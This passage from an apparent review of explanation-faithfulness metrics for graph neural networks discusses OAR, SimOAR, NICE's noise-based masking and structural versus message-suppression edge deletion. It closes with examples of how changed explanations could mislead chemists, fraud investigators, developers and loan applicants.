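Suppose three altered molecules give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and the third is chemically absurd. The plain average is 0.63, but giving the third molecule a tenth of the weight of each of the others raises it to 0.82. If the explanation wrongly marks the carbon–chlorine bond, some of the more natural alterations would break the NH₂ group and lower the probability, so the explanation would correctly score badly.

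OAR stands for "OOD-resistant adversarial robustness", where OOD means "out of distribution". Fang and colleagues first defined the score as the smallest change outside the explanation that alters the label, but they dropped this definition because such a change may not exist and is hard to find. The final version uses random changes instead of searching for the worst case. A good OAR score therefore means that the label usually stays the same under random changes, but a few damaging changes can go undetected.

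A simplified version, SimOAR, drops the autoencoder and limits the changes to a small share of the edges. On MUTAG this cuts the time per graph from 1.78 to 0.96 milliseconds. Without the autoencoder, the user also doesn't have to trust a second opaque model.

Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers with each measure and compared each ranking with the one based on ground truth. The table shows the fraction of the 15 pairs of explainers that were in the same order in both rankings, so guessing would give about 0.5. DSE uses a generative model to fill in the missing part of the graph before running the GNN. BA3 and TR3 are artificial datasets, and MNIST-sp contains handwritten digits converted to graphs.

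| | BA3 | TR3 | MNIST-sp | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| DSE | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| OAR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SimOAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

On MNIST-sp, the usual fidelity test did worse than guessing, and DSE did worse still. Fang and colleagues explain DSE's weakness with the chlorine example. If every molecule with chlorine in the data also has an NH₂ group, the generator will add that group back, and DSE will rate the harmless bond as important.

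The comparison is weak because it judges measures by their agreement with ground truth, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge may not match how the GNN makes its predictions. If a GNN relied on chlorine, a measure that agreed with ground truth would score the wrong explanation higher. The results are good evidence for OAR only where the GNN uses the planted motif or the chemical group.

### NICE: noise instead of deletion

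Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, trace part of the problem to the way GNNExplainer and similar methods multiply the message along each edge by the edge's score. This removes information, but it also tends to make the messages smaller than in the original graph. The messages shrink even when the scores come from the ground truth.

Let $\eta_e$ be edge $e$'s share of the total squared length of all messages in a layer, and $\rho_e$ its score. Masking the first layer leaves a fraction

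$$1 - \sum_e (1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

of the total. If a molecule has 30 bonds with equally long messages, and the mask gives six of them a score of 1 and the rest 0.5, only 40 per cent remains. The shrinkage usually accumulates over later layers, though masking can also make a later message longer by removing one that would have cancelled another.

NICE mixes each message $m_e$ with noise instead:

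$$\tilde{m}_e = \sqrt{\rho_e}\, m_e + \sqrt{1-\rho_e}\;\epsilon_e$$

The noise $\epsilon_e$ has the same length as $m_e$ but a random direction. It is at right angles to the message on average, so the expected squared length of the noisy message is $\rho_e \lVert m_e \rVert^2 + (1-\rho_e)\lVert m_e \rVert^2 = \lVert m_e \rVert^2$, the same as the original. The message ranges from pure noise at $\rho_e = 0$ to intact at $\rho_e = 1$.

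To produce an explanation, a small network assigns each edge a value $\rho_e$, and the GNN runs 16 times with fresh noise. The loss is the sum of the average fall in the log-probability of the original label, a small penalty for variation in this fall between runs, and a penalty on the sum of the $\rho_e$. NICE then moves from pure noise to the learned values in 16 steps and scores each edge by how much it helps to restore the prediction over those steps.

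NICE had the highest AUC against ground truth on all eight molecular benchmarks. Its lead was small on the mutagenicity data (87.1, compared with 85.6 for PGExplainer) and large on the Rings-Max task (84.2, compared with 70.7 for the runner-up). These scores measure accuracy on unaltered graphs, so they don't show whether an explanation stays the same after an edge change.

Luo, Yin and colleagues also directly compared masking and noise on the same edges. The table shows the normalised fall in the prediction on two tasks about rings in molecules.

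| | Masking, correct edges | Masking, random edges | Noise, correct edges | Noise, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The results support the paper's conclusion that noise keeps the GNN closer to its normal operation. But a test of explanations must also score random edges worse than correct ones. With noise, the two scored almost the same on both tasks, while masking at least separated them on Rings-Max. This may be because the noise preserves the length of every message, and the GNN may get useful information from the lengths. NICE is promising as an explainer, but these results give little reason to replace fidelity with its noise.

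### Two meanings of removing an edge

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, November 2026) raises a more basic problem, that researchers use "deletion" for two different operations. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph and recomputes the weights of the remaining edges. Message suppression blocks messages along the edge but leaves the other weights unchanged.

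The example with node d from the first section shows the difference. Structural deletion of the edge a–d raises the probability of "positive" from 0.84 back to 0.88, because a's other edges count for more again. Message suppression leaves it at 0.84, because the message from d carried no information. Whether the GNN "uses" the edge a–d therefore depends on which operation is meant.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two ways of deleting edges always give the same result for GIN, which adds up the neighbours' values. The results can differ for graph convolutional networks and the attention-based GATv2. The researchers used Integrated Gradients to build one edge ranking for each deletion method, then tested both rankings with both methods. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and GNN, each ranking had the larger effect under the method used to build it. An explainer can therefore look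 less faithful than another only because the evaluator deletes edges in a different way.

They also tested fixed rankings from GNNExplainer, and the rankings' scores differed between the two operations in seven of the 11 combinations. In a separate trial, they could not confirm that GNNExplainer's rankings had settled even after 1,600 rounds of optimisation, and the top edges differed substantially between starting points. The graph and the GNN were the same in all these runs, so the differences cannot come from a change in how the GNN made its predictions.

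An explanation can also score well without explaining the model. Di Mauro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Azzolin and colleagues, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, which constructs such explanations.

### Which changes mislead a user

#### Drug candidates

Li and colleagues mention Drug Explorer, a tool that shows explanations to people looking for new uses for existing drugs. In screening, a chemist might also want to know why a GNN labels a candidate toxic. If the explanation switches from one nitro group to another, that is harmless when the chemist only wants one plausible reason to reject the candidate, but it matters when the chemist wants to redesign the molecule, because removing one group leaves the other. The chemist could catch this mistake by running the GNN on the redesigned molecule before making it.

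An explainer's error is more dangerous when a chemist uses the explanation to draw a conclusion that cannot be checked with the GNN, such as which part of a drug makes it effective. The chemist might then design a series of new compounds that keep the wrong part. But if the GNN relies on a different group after a small edit, the new explanation is correct, and it would be a mistake to keep applying the old one to the edited molecule.

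#### Accounts linked to a malicious user

In the example from Li and colleagues, a malicious user adds links to ordinary accounts, and the explainer then marks those links. Even a faithful explanation can do harm here. The GNN may really use the new links, but that doesn't make the ordinary accounts suspicious. A link can affect the prediction just by diluting the user's other links, as a–d did. Message suppression would show whether anything about an ordinary account itself affected the prediction, but flagging that account would still require evidence about its own behaviour.

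If the explanation switches from one malicious contact to another, the change is harmless as long as the investigator only has to justify flagging the original user. But an investigator who wants to find the whole group may miss every contact the explanation leaves out.

#### Debugging a model

Ying and colleagues suggest using explanations to find and correct systematic mistakes before a model goes into use. A changed explanation helps with this if it reflects the GNN's real behaviour. Suppose a GNN has learned to treat both nitro groups and chlorine as signs of mutagenicity. A developer who sees only explanations with nitro groups will think the model is sound. If a small edit to the molecule switches the explanation to chlorine, the developer can see that the model mistakenly relies on chlorine too.

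An explainer error may instead lead the developer to try to fix a fault that the GNN doesn't have. Comparing explanations with ground truth is a poor safeguard, because an explanation that matches the chemistry may hide a flaw in the GNN. A better check is to build complete graphs that contain the suspected pattern without the real cause, as Wang and Shen did with their false motifs. If the suspected pattern is chlorine, the developer could run the GNN on real, harmless molecules that contain it, which avoids testing the GNN on a fragment.

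#### Contested decisions

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* adds the legal concern that when explanations are ambiguous, a model's provider can choose one that is hard to contest. Suppose a bank's GNN rejects a loan application for two reasons, either of which is enough, and one of them rests on a false record. If the bank shows only the other reason, its explanation is faithful, but the applicant never learns about the false record. Correcting the record alone would not reverse the decision, but the applicant needs to know both reasons to have any chance of reversing it.
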